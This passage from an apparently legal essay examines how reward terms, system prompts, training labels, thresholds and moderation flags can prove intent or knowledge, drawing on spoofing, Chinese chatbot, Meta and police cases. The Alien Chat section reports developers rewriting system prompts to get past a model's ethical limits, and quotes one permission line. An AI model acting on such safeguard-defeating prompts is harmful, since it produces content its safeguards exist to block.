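A learned model could break that link, as with Bathaee's trading program, whose developer could honestly have answered "that's just how it was trained". But suppose an engineer had given a program the following reward, and not profit alone:

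$$R = \text{profit} - \beta \times (\text{contracts filled on large orders})$$

If $\beta$ is zero, the program can let a large order go through whenever that is profitable. If $\beta$ is high, the program will learn to withdraw large orders before anyone accepts them. Someone chose $\beta$, and prosecutors could ask that person what the regulator asked Coscia. A firm worried about risk would have good reason to penalise large positions of every kind, but a penalty that applied only to the orders on one side of the scheme would be harder to explain.

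### The programmer who built a tool

Prosecutors had less success against Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written software for Navinder Sarao, a London trader. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. Prosecutors then charged Thakkar with conspiracy and two counts of spoofing. The disputed software function kept Sarao's orders at the "back of the book". Exchanges commonly fill orders at the same price in the sequence they arrive, so an order that keeps returning to the back of the queue is unlikely to trade. The function looks much like Coscia's rule for escaping a partial fill.

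At trial in 2019, the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy because there was no evidence of an agreement between him and Sarao. The jury could not agree on the spoofing counts, and the government decided not to retry him (Perkins Coie, *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case*, 2019). Ten of the twelve jurors reportedly favoured acquittal.

According to Perkins Coie, the central question was whether Thakkar knew that Sarao would use the software to manipulate the market. Thakkar said that they had never met in person and that Sarao had told him only that he planned to keep his orders at the back of the book. Perkins Coie adds that Thakkar's company received $24,000 for the work and no share of the millions Sarao made. Coscia had told Park what the orders were for, whereas Sarao, by Thakkar's account, had described only what the software should do. Park was never charged, even though he had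 heard the word "decoy".

Lawyers at Thompson Hine wrote in Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions* that the outcome of Thakkar's trial cast doubt on similar charges against people who provide technical services to traders, but they advised those people to be ready to defend themselves. A hung jury doesn't settle any question of law, and two of the twelve jurors apparently thought Thakkar guilty.

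The same difficulty would arise with a company that sells a fraud model to many banks. If one bank uses it to drive out customers from a poor neighbourhood, the bank's specification may show the bank's purpose but is little evidence of the vendor's. A claimant would need evidence linking the vendor to the bank's purpose, such as an email in which the bank explained its plan to the vendor or a fee that rose with the number of closed accounts.

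### Alien Chat's system prompts

In China, prosecutors have recently won convictions by relying on system prompts much as prosecutors in Chicago relied on Park's testimony. Alien Chat, a companion app launched in 2023, used a language model from abroad to give paying members an AI partner to talk to. Users reported it to the authorities, and in April 2024 police arrested two of the people behind it. By then it had about 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid, and had collected more than 3.6 million yuan (about $520,000) in fees.

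In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted both developers of making obscene material for profit, sentencing one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. The court found that they had written and modified system prompts to get past the model's ethical limits, which allowed it to keep producing obscene content. The South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) quotes a line of the prompt stating that "explicit language, graphic violence, dark topics and explicit sexual content are expected".

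Both defendants appealed. Zhou Xiaoyang, a lawyer for one of them, said that his client had pleaded not guilty, had never meant to build a pornographic chatbot, and had edited the prompt to make the model more intelligent and better at meeting users' emotional needs. Zhou also said that foreign models at the time tended to produce pornographic replies anyway, and that technical experts had supported this point.

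The repeated edits to the prompts were more damaging evidence than any single line. *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026) reports that the court cited evidence that the model would not have kept producing obscene content without them. Investigators found that the defendants made the edits to help sexual conversations run more smoothly, not to improve performance. A single line saying that explicit content is "expected" could be a permission, like one a thriller writer might use to stop a model refusing to describe a murder. Repeated edits in the same direction are harder to read that way because they suggest that someone looked at the results and wanted more.

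Zhou's point about the foreign models is compatible with the court's finding, since a model might produce obscene replies occasionally without the prompt edits and constantly with them. Running the same conversations with the original and the edited prompt would show how much the edits contributed, but evidence of the reason for them would still have to come from messages, change requests or witnesses.

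The outputs give some support to both sides. The police had experts examine 12,495 stretches of chat from 150 randomly chosen paying users, and the experts classed 3,618 (29 per cent) as obscene. Most of the sampled chat was not obscene, which fits the idea of a companion app, but the obscene passages came from 141 of the 150 users. The Yangtse Evening Post's *Appeal Ruling in "China's First Pornography Case Against an AI Service Provider"* (2026) reports that the first court also found the makers had promoted the app with a ranking of popular characters and rewards for the users who wrote them. The makers' choice of which characters to reward would be good evidence of what they considered success.

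The Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court heard the appeal in January and May 2026. On 3 December it left both sentences unchanged but altered the offence to "making and disseminating" obscene material for profit (Liu, 2026, *Appeal Verdict in China's First Case of an AI Developer Jailed over Pornography*, Beijing News). Earlier, the police had detained one defendant for making obscene material, prosecutors had charged him with disseminating it, and the trial court had convicted him of making it. The prompts let the trial court treat the developers, rather than the users who typed the messages, as the makers of the content, so they were evidence of what the defendants did as well as what they wanted.

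Some Chinese lawyers dispute that step. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, argued that developers only supply a tool and at most help users produce pornography. He also questioned punishing the helpers when nobody has charged the users. This resembles Thakkar's defence, but Thakkar handed his software to a customer, whereas the makers of Alien Chat ran the service themselves, collected the fees and could see what their edits did.

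Legal Daily's *Developers Jailed for "Training" an AI Model to Output Obscene Images for Profit* (2026) describes a case in which a court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, rejected a similar argument. A programmer surnamed Zheng came across a foreign pornographic chatbot in 2024, decided to make one like it and recruited five others. They rewrote system prompts to defeat the model's safeguards, set up characters to steer the conversation and added a function for making obscene images. The defendants argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had real control over the output. It sentenced the six to prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

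The evidence of purpose looks stronger in Zheng's case than in the Shanghai one. Zheng had a pornographic product in mind before he wrote a prompt, and experts classified more than 9,000 of 12,500 sampled still images as obscene.

Written rules for a chatbot's behaviour are also at issue in the US case *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents allege that OpenAI loosened ChatGPT's rules before their son's suicide, and the company denies causing his death.

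### A label chosen for convenience

The brief in *Coscia* and the prompts in the Chinese cases were written in words, but most training labels are only a column in a table, and a harmful choice of label can look exactly like an innocent one. The standard example comes from a hospital program that Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019).

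American hospitals used the program to find patients with complex needs who would benefit from extra nursing help and easier appointments. Its developer had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. The researchers compared the scores of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital with their medical records. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the extra help. At that score, Black patients had on average 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

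The program did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. So a model that predicted spending accurately would underestimate how ill Black patients were. The researchers calculated that removing the gap would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

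Nothing in the study suggests that anyone intended this. Hospitals already had organized cost data, need is hard to measure, and one aim of such programs is to save money. When the researchers contacted the developer, it confirmed the result on about 3.7 million patients. They then worked together on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84 per cent.

### From the same label to three different findings

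The same label could support different findings about the developer's state of mind, depending on the documents behind it. Suppose the developer had compared cost with a measure of illness, found that illness better identified the patients who would benefit, and chosen cost because it kept Black patients out of an expensive programme. A message giving that reason would prove purpose. Without the message, a claimant might still point out that the team had rejected the more accurate label, but the developer could offer an innocent reason, such as cleaner data or a deadline. The claimant would then want to check whether the team had mentioned that reason at the time.

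Suppose nobody wanted to exclude Black patients, but an analyst warned, with figures, that using cost as the label would understate their needs. A manager who read the warning and approved the label anyway knew what would happen, or at least knew the risk. This may be enough for a claim based on recklessness, but it does not necessarily prove discriminatory intent. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for military veterans, nearly all of whom were men, although legislators must have known it would disadvantage women. The Court held that the constitutional claim required a decision made "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it.

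So the warning could be enough to decide one claim but not another. A jury can still consider the manager's response as part of the evidence of purpose. If the label was easy to correct and the manager had no reason to keep it, it is less believable that the manager kept it merely "in spite of" its effects.

Suppose a small hospital company downloads a data set with the cost label already attached and trains a model on it. Nobody there chose to predict cost rather than illness, and perhaps nobody knew there was a choice, so the label shows nothing about their purpose. At most, they were negligent in not asking what the column meant. This changes if the data came with notes describing the racial gap and somebody read them, or if somebody suspected a problem and deliberately avoided looking. A well-known study of the problem makes it less plausible that an experienced team had never heard of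 it, but does not prove that a particular manager knew about it.

### Labels that somebody else supplied

Companies often pay contractors to label examples, so a defendant can fairly object that the labels show the contractors' opinions. If a bank hires an outside firm to mark threatening messages, and the workers mark those written in a particular dialect more often, nobody at the bank may have wanted that. But the bank wrote the instructions, chose the sample answers, and may have rejected some batches as wrong. If its staff rejected every batch that treated the dialect fairly, those rejections would be good evidence of what the bank wanted. If they wrote one vague sentence of instructions and never checked the work, that would suggest carelessness but not much more. Insiders have described loose labelling for Lavender, an Israeli military targeting system, which raises the same question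 about who set the rule.

Other labels come from past decisions, as when a company trains a hiring model on records of whom it hired before. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, gives the example of St George's Hospital in London, which built a program to sort medical school applicants based on its earlier admissions decisions. Those decisions had disfavoured women and ethnic minorities, and Barocas and Selbst write that the hospital unknowingly automated the prejudice. The staff who made the original decisions may have intended to discriminate, but the people who built the program may have thought they were saving time, and their state of mind has to be proved separately.

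The age of the data gives a defendant only a limited defence, because training a system to repeat past decisions is a design choice. A company that has settled discrimination claims about its past hiring knows that the labels may reflect discrimination. If its managers then describe those labels in the specification as a record of "good candidates", it would be reasonable to ask them why.

### Hiding a purpose behind a proxy

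A proxy is an input or label that stands in for something else, as cost stood in for need. Barocas and Selbst warn of masking, in which a prejudiced decision-maker deliberately exploits the same steps that cause accidental bias. An employer that wants to hire few women could choose a label such as "never took more than a month off", collect examples that make women look like worse workers, or include inputs closely associated with sex. Each choice would look neutral in the specification, and the employer could blame the model for the result.

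This is a serious objection to relying on design documents, because a careful wrongdoer will write them with a court in mind. Barocas and Selbst themselves expect unintentional discrimination to be much more common, partly because prejudiced people have simpler ways to discriminate. Masking also takes effort, because the employer has to find a proxy that excludes women, and somebody has to check the results by sex to know that it does. A deleted experiment, or a request to try a list of inputs until the share of women falls, may remain in the engineers' records even if the final specification contains nothing incriminating. The business reason also begins to look like a pretext if a month's leave years ago hardly predicts performance and the employer had a more accurate label available.

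The size of the team also affects how much evidence of purpose there is. Coscia gave the innocent-sounding explanation that he wanted "a program to make a market as tight as possible", but he had to tell Park enough about the real plan for Park to build it. A large company may need to involve data engineers, a vendor and a validation team, any of whom might later testify. Someone who trains a model alone, using a plausible proxy and with no reason to write down their real aim, may leave the same design record as an honest person.

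## Threshold settings as evidence of accepted risk

Someone who hides a bad purpose behind a proxy still has to choose a threshold, the score at which the model acts. This number is often recorded with a date and an approver's name, and it largely determines how many people the system wrongly catches for each one it rightly catches. A threshold seldom proves that anybody wanted those errors, but it can be good evidence that somebody accepted them, provided the court knows what the number meant to the person who chose it.

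### The costs behind a number

Suppose the bank's model gives a customer a probability $p$ of being a fraudster. Freezing her account is a mistake if she is honest, and that mistake has a cost $C_{FP}$, for a false positive. Leaving the account open is a mistake if she is a fraudster, and that has a cost $C_{FN}$, for a false negative, meaning a true case that the system misses. On average, freezing does less damage when

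$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If the bank sets its threshold $t$ by this rule, anyone who knows $t$ can work backwards to the costs:

$$\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}} = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 0.5 implies that acting wrongly and wrongly holding back are equally bad. At the risk committee's 0.90, acting wrongly counts as nine times as bad, and at 0.95 it counts as 19 times as bad. A bank that froze accounts at 0.2 would be acting as though missing a theft were four times as bad as locking out an honest customer. A manager who told jurors that she had worried a great deal about honest customers would have trouble explaining that threshold.

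It also matters whose costs the committee included in its calculation. A stolen transfer may cost the bank money, while a customer with a frozen account bears the cost of missed rent herself. If the committee's working papers include only the bank's losses, they show that the committee gave customers' losses no weight, which is stronger evidence than the threshold alone.

The arithmetic works only if the scores are true probabilities. Statisticians call a model calibrated if its scores match how often the cases turn out to be true, so that about 90 per cent of the cases scored at 0.90 are true. Training can break that match, for instance if the bank's engineers counted a missed fraud as ten times worse than a false alarm. A model trained that way tends to inflate the odds of fraud tenfold. Unless somebody corrects the scores, 0.90 then corresponds to a true probability of about 0.47, and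 the implied cost ratio falls from nine to one to slightly below one to one. An expert who didn't know about the weighting would overestimate the bank's caution about false alarms.

Facial recognition scores usually measure how similar two images are, but they are often misread as the probability of a correct match. The Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.6 on its live cameras in 2024–25, and 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts were correct, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Anyone who read 0.6 as a probability would expect far more errors.

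Staffing can also determine the threshold. If analysts can review only 1,000 cases a month, a manager may pick whatever score produces 1,000 flags, so the threshold reflects the size of the team. A vendor's default setting reveals nothing about the priorities of a deployer who never examined it. In either case the claimant needs other documents, such as a budget request stating how many cases the team would miss, or a manual with instructions for customers to choose their own threshold. Some thresholds, like OpenAI's rule for referring users to the police, are written in words and give no ratio.

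### A signed table, an unread table and no table

Take a government agency that screens 100,000 people for benefit fraud, of whom 2,000 are really committing it. Its engineers have tested two thresholds.

| | High threshold | Low threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 1,000 | 3,000 | +2,000 |
| Rightly flagged | 850 | 1,500 | +650 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 1,500 | +1,350 |
| Fraudsters missed | 1,150 | 500 | −650 |

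Lowering the threshold adds 650 correct flags and 1,350 wrong ones. An official who picks the lower setting because of these results accepts that catching one more fraudster is worth wrongly flagging about two more honest claimants. This inference depends only on the counts, so it holds even if the scores are not probabilities.

The same results can be described much more favourably. The low threshold wrongly flags 1.5 per cent of honest people (1,500 of 98,000), yet half of the people it flags are honest. An official who saw only the 1.5 per cent figure may sincerely have thought that errors were rare, so a claimant needs the version of the results that she saw.

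If she signed the full table and approved the low threshold, she knew to a practical certainty that the system would wrongly flag many people, probably around 1,500. Whether that makes her blameworthy depends on what a flag does. The risk may be easy to justify if a clerk simply rereads the claimant's form, but it is much harder to justify if the agency stops the payments. Having signed the table, she also cannot say that the errors surprised her.

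Proof that the table reached her inbox is not enough for recklessness, because if she never opened it, she did not know the figures. But a covering message asking her to check the error rates before approval, together with a reply from her, would show that she knew there was a danger and went ahead without learning its size. If she left the file closed because she expected bad news, a prosecutor could argue wilful blindness. If it was just one of hundreds of unread attachments, the claimant can probably show only negligence.

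If nobody made a table, negligence is the natural claim, since a careful agency would measure its errors before cutting off people's money. To prove more than negligence, the claimant needs other evidence that somebody saw the danger, such as an engineer's request for a test that a manager turned down.

Deployers have an incentive not to test, because testing creates evidence that they knew about the errors. But a signed table can also record the reasons for the decision, which weakens that incentive. An agency that weighed the errors and added a human check can better answer a charge of recklessness than one that never examined them.

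### Knowing that somebody will suffer

The official knew that the system would wrongly flag about 1,500 people, but she did not know that it would flag any particular claimant. Kenneth Simons, an American law professor, calls this "statistical knowledge" in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). He argues that it is generally less blameworthy than knowing that one's conduct will harm a particular person.

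The best argument for the distinction concerns scale. If a firm makes 10,000 independent flags, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is above 99.99 per cent. A small firm that makes ten flags, each with a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, has only a 65 per cent chance of wronging anybody. If practical certainty that someone would be wronged were enough for knowledge, the large, careful firm would have knowledge and the small, careless one would not. Any sufficiently large railway or vaccine programme would also count as knowingly injuring people.

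The American Law Institute's Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law of civil wrongs, takes a similar approach. A person can intend a harm by being substantially certain that it will happen, but a comment limits this rule to harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small class of people in a localised area.

Someone who poisons one bottle on a supermarket shelf doesn't know who will buy it, but few people would think that makes the killing less deliberate. So not knowing the victim's name cannot be what matters. The difference between the poisoner and the railway has more to do with how much risk each person bears and whether anything justifies it.

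The benefits agency falls somewhere between them. Before the system runs, each honest claimant faces a 1.5 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged. Afterwards, the agency has a list of 3,000 claimants and knows that about half are honest. Stopping payment to everyone on that list looks much more like harming a known group than running a railway does. But any one person on it has only a one in two chance of being honest, which is far from practical certainty.

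Whether statistical knowledge is enough may therefore depend on the wording of the claim. If a statute punishes an official for knowingly withholding money from a person entitled to it, the table probably doesn't prove knowledge about any one claimant, and recklessness is the better fit because it concerns risk. A claim that a company knew its service exposed the public to fraud concerns a practice, and statistical knowledge is the kind it requires. Similar arguments arise over the error rates that insiders have reported for military targeting systems.

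### Meta's 95 per cent rule

In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram (reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems predicted with at least 95 per cent certainty that the advertiser was committing fraud. Likely scammers who scored lower could stay, but had to pay surcharges, which Meta called "penalty bids", to win the auctions that decide which ads people see. According to a December 2024 document, users saw an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. According to another, Meta's income from such ads was about $7 billion a year.

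If the predictions were calibrated, the formula implies that Meta treated banning an honest advertiser as 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster on the platform. That seems extraordinary when victims can lose their savings.

But the formula applies only if the sole alternative to a ban is doing nothing, and Meta could also impose a surcharge. The ratio therefore compares the extra harm of banning an honest advertiser rather than surcharging it with the extra harm of surcharging a fraudster rather than banning it. If the surcharge drove most fraudsters out of the auctions, the remaining harm would be small, and a 95 per cent threshold would be easier to defend. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said tests in the months after the surcharge began showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

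Revenue complicates the inference in the other direction. Suppose a ban costs the company income $R$ whether or not the advertiser is honest. Let $C$ be the harm that a wrongful ban does to an honest advertiser, and $H$ the harm to users that banning a fraudster prevents. Banning is then worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C+R}{C+H}$$

The threshold is 0.95 when $R = 0$ and $C = 19H$, and also when $C = H = 1$ and $R = 0.9$. The threshold alone therefore does not show whether a company is worried about honest advertisers or reluctant to lose fraudsters' money.

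Other documents might show that Meta accepted the risk. According to one from February 2025, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions costing more than 0.15 per cent of Meta's total revenue, or about $135 million in that half-year. The manager noted that this limit covered both scam ads and "benign" ads blocked by mistake, so revenue lost by blocking scams counted toward it. Stone replied that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

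The documents also describe a second threshold, which varied by advertiser. Meta would block a small advertiser after at least eight flags for financial fraud, but some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay on the platform. Large advertisers run more ads and so collect more false flags, which would justify some difference. A claimant would want to know whether anyone at Meta had worked out how much difference was justified.

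Stone said that the documents gave "a selective view" and that the company had cut user reports of scam ads by 58 per cent in 18 months. The documents include plans to reduce the share of revenue from scams and other banned ads from an estimated 10.1 per cent in 2024 to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025. These targets are evidence against the idea that Meta wanted fraud for its own sake. They are also evidence that its executives knew roughly how much fraud there was, although Stone called the 10.1 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive".

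Santa Clara County, California, sued Meta in May 2026, relying heavily on the Reuters reports. Its *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) alleges that Meta can adjust the number of illicit ads people see, for example by raising the 95 per cent threshold, to smooth its earnings or hit revenue targets. The county alleges this "on information and belief", the usual wording for a claim that a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove at first hand. Proof would have to come from the threshold's change history. If somebody raised the threshold shortly before the end of a weak quarter, and a message linked the change to that quarter's results, the setting would be evidence of why the company ran the ads as well as what it tolerated.

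Meta says that the Reuters report behind the suit "distorts our motives", that the company removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, and that it will fight the case (Wagner, 2026, *Santa Clara County is suing Meta*).

California's false advertising statute covers misleading statements if the defendant knew, or with reasonable care should have known, that they were misleading, so the county doesn't have to show that Meta wanted anyone to lose money. The complaint quotes Meta's public assurance that it removes content that breaks its policies "as soon as we become aware of it". It therefore matters whether a company is aware of a scam when its software rates an advertiser at 94 per cent. The Model Penal Code, which is written for criminal cases, treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes otherwise. A score in a database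 doesn't by itself make anyone aware of a scam. But the people who designed the surcharge had to decide what a score of 94 per cent meant, and could give evidence about it.

In October 2026, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over fraudulent ads, alleging that the company knowingly exposed vulnerable users to scams (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). Three people who say they lost money to crypto scams also filed a class action, alleging that Meta helped to create, place and target the ads (Kitson, 2026, *Meta sued over crypto fraud*).

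Some of the litigation depends on issues unrelated to anyone's state of mind. A California federal judge dismissed one class action because federal securities law barred the state-law claims, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*. In another case, the Consumer Federation of America argues that Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from liability for other people's content, does not give Meta sweeping immunity (MediaPost, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). A judge who accepted the Section 230 defence might never need to consider what the 95 per cent threshold shows about intent.

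### A police threshold that went up and came down

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software returns photographs whose similarity scores are above a threshold. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025), a joint investigation with the Guardian, reconstructs how police chiefs changed that threshold.

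In September 2024 police chiefs learned from a review by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, that the software suggested the wrong person more often when the picture showed a woman, a Black person or anyone aged 40 or under. In response, the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the next month. According to its documents, the higher setting had cut the share of searches producing a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent and had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

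The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives error rates at two match thresholds. The testers used photographs of 401 volunteers and a reference set of about 180,000 custody images. At a threshold of 0.9, the software found the right person in 91.9 per cent of searches and made no false matches. At 0.8, when the person searched for was not in the reference set, the software wrongly returned somebody in 0.04 per cent of searches for white subjects, 4.0 per cent for Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent for Black subjects. For Black women the figure was 9.9 per cent.

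The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that, "at the operational setting used by police", the software found a true match in over 99 per cent of searches but was more likely, in certain circumstances, to wrongly include people from some groups in its results. The laboratory found neither result at 0.9, so the police were presumably using a lower threshold.

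The chiefs learned of the problem, tried a remedy, saw it work and withdrew it, which is unusually good evidence of what they knew. Before September 2024, a claimant could perhaps have accused them of testing too late. From October, they knew that particular groups faced extra risk and that a different setting reduced it. Ministers learned of the bias the same month, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The data protection regulator, the ICO, heard about it only in late 2025, which it called "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

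Recklessness also requires the risk to be unjustifiable, and the evidence on that is incomplete. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month, so if the council's percentages hold across all of them, the higher threshold reduced searches with a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500 a month. Nobody has published how many of the lost 10,500 would have led to the right person. If most would have, the police had a serious reason to return to the lower threshold, but if most were wrong, they gave up very little by keeping the higher one.

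Nothing in the reported documents suggests that anyone wanted the software to misidentify Black women. *Feeney* would be an obstacle to an American constitutional claim, because the chiefs seem to have acted in spite of the bias and not because of it. British equality law lets claimants prove indirect discrimination without proving intent, but a court that finds the discrimination unintentional must consider other remedies before it awards damages.

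Police defend the threshold as only the first step in the process. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must check each match, and officers may treat the result as intelligence but never as evidence. According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025. The Home Office also said it had bought a replacement algorithm with no significant bias.

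A police inspectorate examined those safeguards in 2026. It found that some investigators did not know the results were intelligence and that some made too few further enquiries before acting on them, according to the Guardian's coverage as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). A chief who approved the lower threshold in October 2024 may honestly have believed that the checks would catch the errors, but that belief is harder to maintain for a chief who has read the inspectors' report and leaves it unchanged.

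### Tightening the threshold after the harm

If the bank freezes a customer's account in March and raises its threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 in June, her lawyer will want to tell jurors that the bank has admitted its mistake. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence usually prevents this. When a later measure would have made the harm less likely, the claimant cannot use it to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. California has a similar rule for its state courts.

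The main reason for the rule is that companies might leave a dangerous setting unchanged if their opponents could use the fix as evidence. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because a change in June shows what the bank knew by then, and proving recklessness requires showing what it knew in March.

The lawyer can still use the change for other purposes. If a bank witness testifies that no higher threshold would have been workable, the June setting is admissible to show that one was. Testimony only that 0.90 seemed reasonable at the time probably does not make the change admissible, because almost every defendant says that. Some courts also admit changes that a regulator required, since a defendant does not need to be encouraged to make a change it was ordered to make.

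The date of the harm matters because software settings can change many times. If the bank raises its threshold in June, finds that it is missing too many thieves and lowers it again in September, a customer whose account it freezes in October can put both changes before the jury. The increase is not a later measure in her case because it came before her loss, and the rule does not cover the decrease because it made her loss more likely. The British police changes followed the same pattern, and an American claimant whom the software wrongly matched in 2025 could have relied on both changes.

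Several federal appeals courts have also held that the rule covers the safety measure but not the investigation that led to it. The jurors in the March customer's case might therefore never hear that the bank moved the threshold to 0.99, but still see the analysis that persuaded the committee to make the change, including a count of the honest customers the bank had locked out that spring.

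## Automated flags and human-review records as evidence of knowledge

The count of locked-out customers in the bank's spring analysis would have come from its automated flags and its analysts' review notes. Claimants often present flags as proof that a company knew about a case. In several lawsuits against OpenAI, plaintiffs allege that its software had flagged a user as a danger months before somebody died. Whether that means OpenAI knew of the danger depends mostly on who had seen the flag.

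### Who saw the flag

Often nobody sees an automated flag. A classifier, which is a model that sorts items into categories, scores a message, the score goes into a database, and the software may respond by itself, for instance by showing a helpline number. Like Meta's score for an advertiser, such a flag makes nobody aware of the case, but it is evidence of what the company could have known. It is also some evidence that the people who built the classifier thought the danger common enough to look for. If managers received a weekly chart of flags, they had statistical knowledge that some users were in danger but did not know about any particular user.

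A flag that a reviewer has opened is much better evidence of knowledge than an unopened one, because at least one person knows what the user wrote. For most civil claims, the law treats a company as knowing what its employees learn on the job. But a reviewer can know what a user wrote without believing that the user will act on it. A reviewer who thinks a violent passage comes from a draft novel is not consciously disregarding a risk, even if a colleague would have been alarmed. The reviewer's notes are therefore important evidence of what she believed, and a bare entry such as "closed, no violation" leaves both sides free to argue about it.

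A claimant's best evidence is a record of managers receiving a reviewer's warning and deciding how to respond, because it shows that they knew of the risk when they made the decision. In California, such a record may also determine whether a jury can award punitive damages. Under section 3294 of the Civil Code, a company owes them for an employee's malice only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally involved, for example by authorising or ratifying what the employee did. A junior reviewer's bad decision is normally not enough, so claimants have good reason to look for evidence that senior people were involved.

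### What general awareness proves

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a claim based on general awareness alone. A gunman acting for Islamic State killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal statute that covers anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that the companies had known for years that the group was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to remove it. The companies denied knowingly helping with the attack.

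Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for a unanimous Court, held that the claim failed even if everything the relatives alleged was true. Aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. The less a defendant helped, the more it must have known to be liable. The companies' software recommended the group's posts the same way it recommended everyone else's, and the relatives did not allege that the group had used the platforms to plan the attack.

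The relatives came closer to alleging a review record when they said that Google had reviewed and approved some of the group's videos for a share of advertising revenue. Thomas objected that they had not said how many videos Google approved, what the videos showed or how much Google paid, so Google might have approved a single video and shared $50. A claimant relying on human review probably has to say what the reviewer saw and what the company then did for the person concerned.

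The Court was interpreting one federal statute, and it left open cases in which a company provides its service in an unusual way or has a separate duty to act. But California courts have a similar rule. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a state appeals court held that aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the specific wrong, so a bank's vague suspicion that a customer was doing something wrong was not enough.

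### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *First Amended Complaint*, which Edelson PC filed in October 2025, alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, scoring 181 of them above 50 per cent and 23 above 90 per cent. It also alleges that the number of flagged messages per week rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April 2025, but that the last image he uploaded, which showed preparations for his death, scored 0 per cent.

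The parents allege that OpenAI's systems documented their son's decline "in real-time". If the software stored those scores as he typed, OpenAI held a dated list of warnings while he was still alive, and its lawyers would have to explain what the company did with it. But someone may instead have calculated the scores after his death. The parents found his conversations by searching his devices, and OpenAI lets outside programmers submit text or images for scoring through its Moderation API, the tool to which the complaint attributes the 0 per cent score. Anyone with the transcripts could have produced such figures, just as they could have counted the 213 times the complaint says he mentioned suicide.

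Scores calculated later would prove much less. They would show that OpenAI had a tool that could detect the danger, which supports a claim that the product was badly designed or that a careful company would have used the tool. They would not show that any warning existed in April 2025, and a newer version of the classifier might score the messages differently than an older one would have. The complaint alleges both that the software flagged the messages and that further analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" warning signs. The second allegation is about what OpenAI could have done.

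OpenAI's own logs should show whether a score existed on a given date, which version of the classifier produced it and what happened next. Even scores recorded at the time would not establish who, if anyone, read them. In a blog post on the day the parents first sued, OpenAI said that human reviewers examined conversations in which users planned to harm others, and that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. If no employee ever read self-harm flags, the 377 flags cannot prove that anyone knew about this boy. The parents would then have to show that somebody chose to leave such flags unread, knowing how many users were in his position.

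OpenAI can cite the 0 per cent score as evidence that its software gave no warning at the most dangerous moment. The parents can reply that the classifier judged the image without considering the months of explicit conversations before it, and that its designers should have expected it to miss such cases.

#### The changes to the rules

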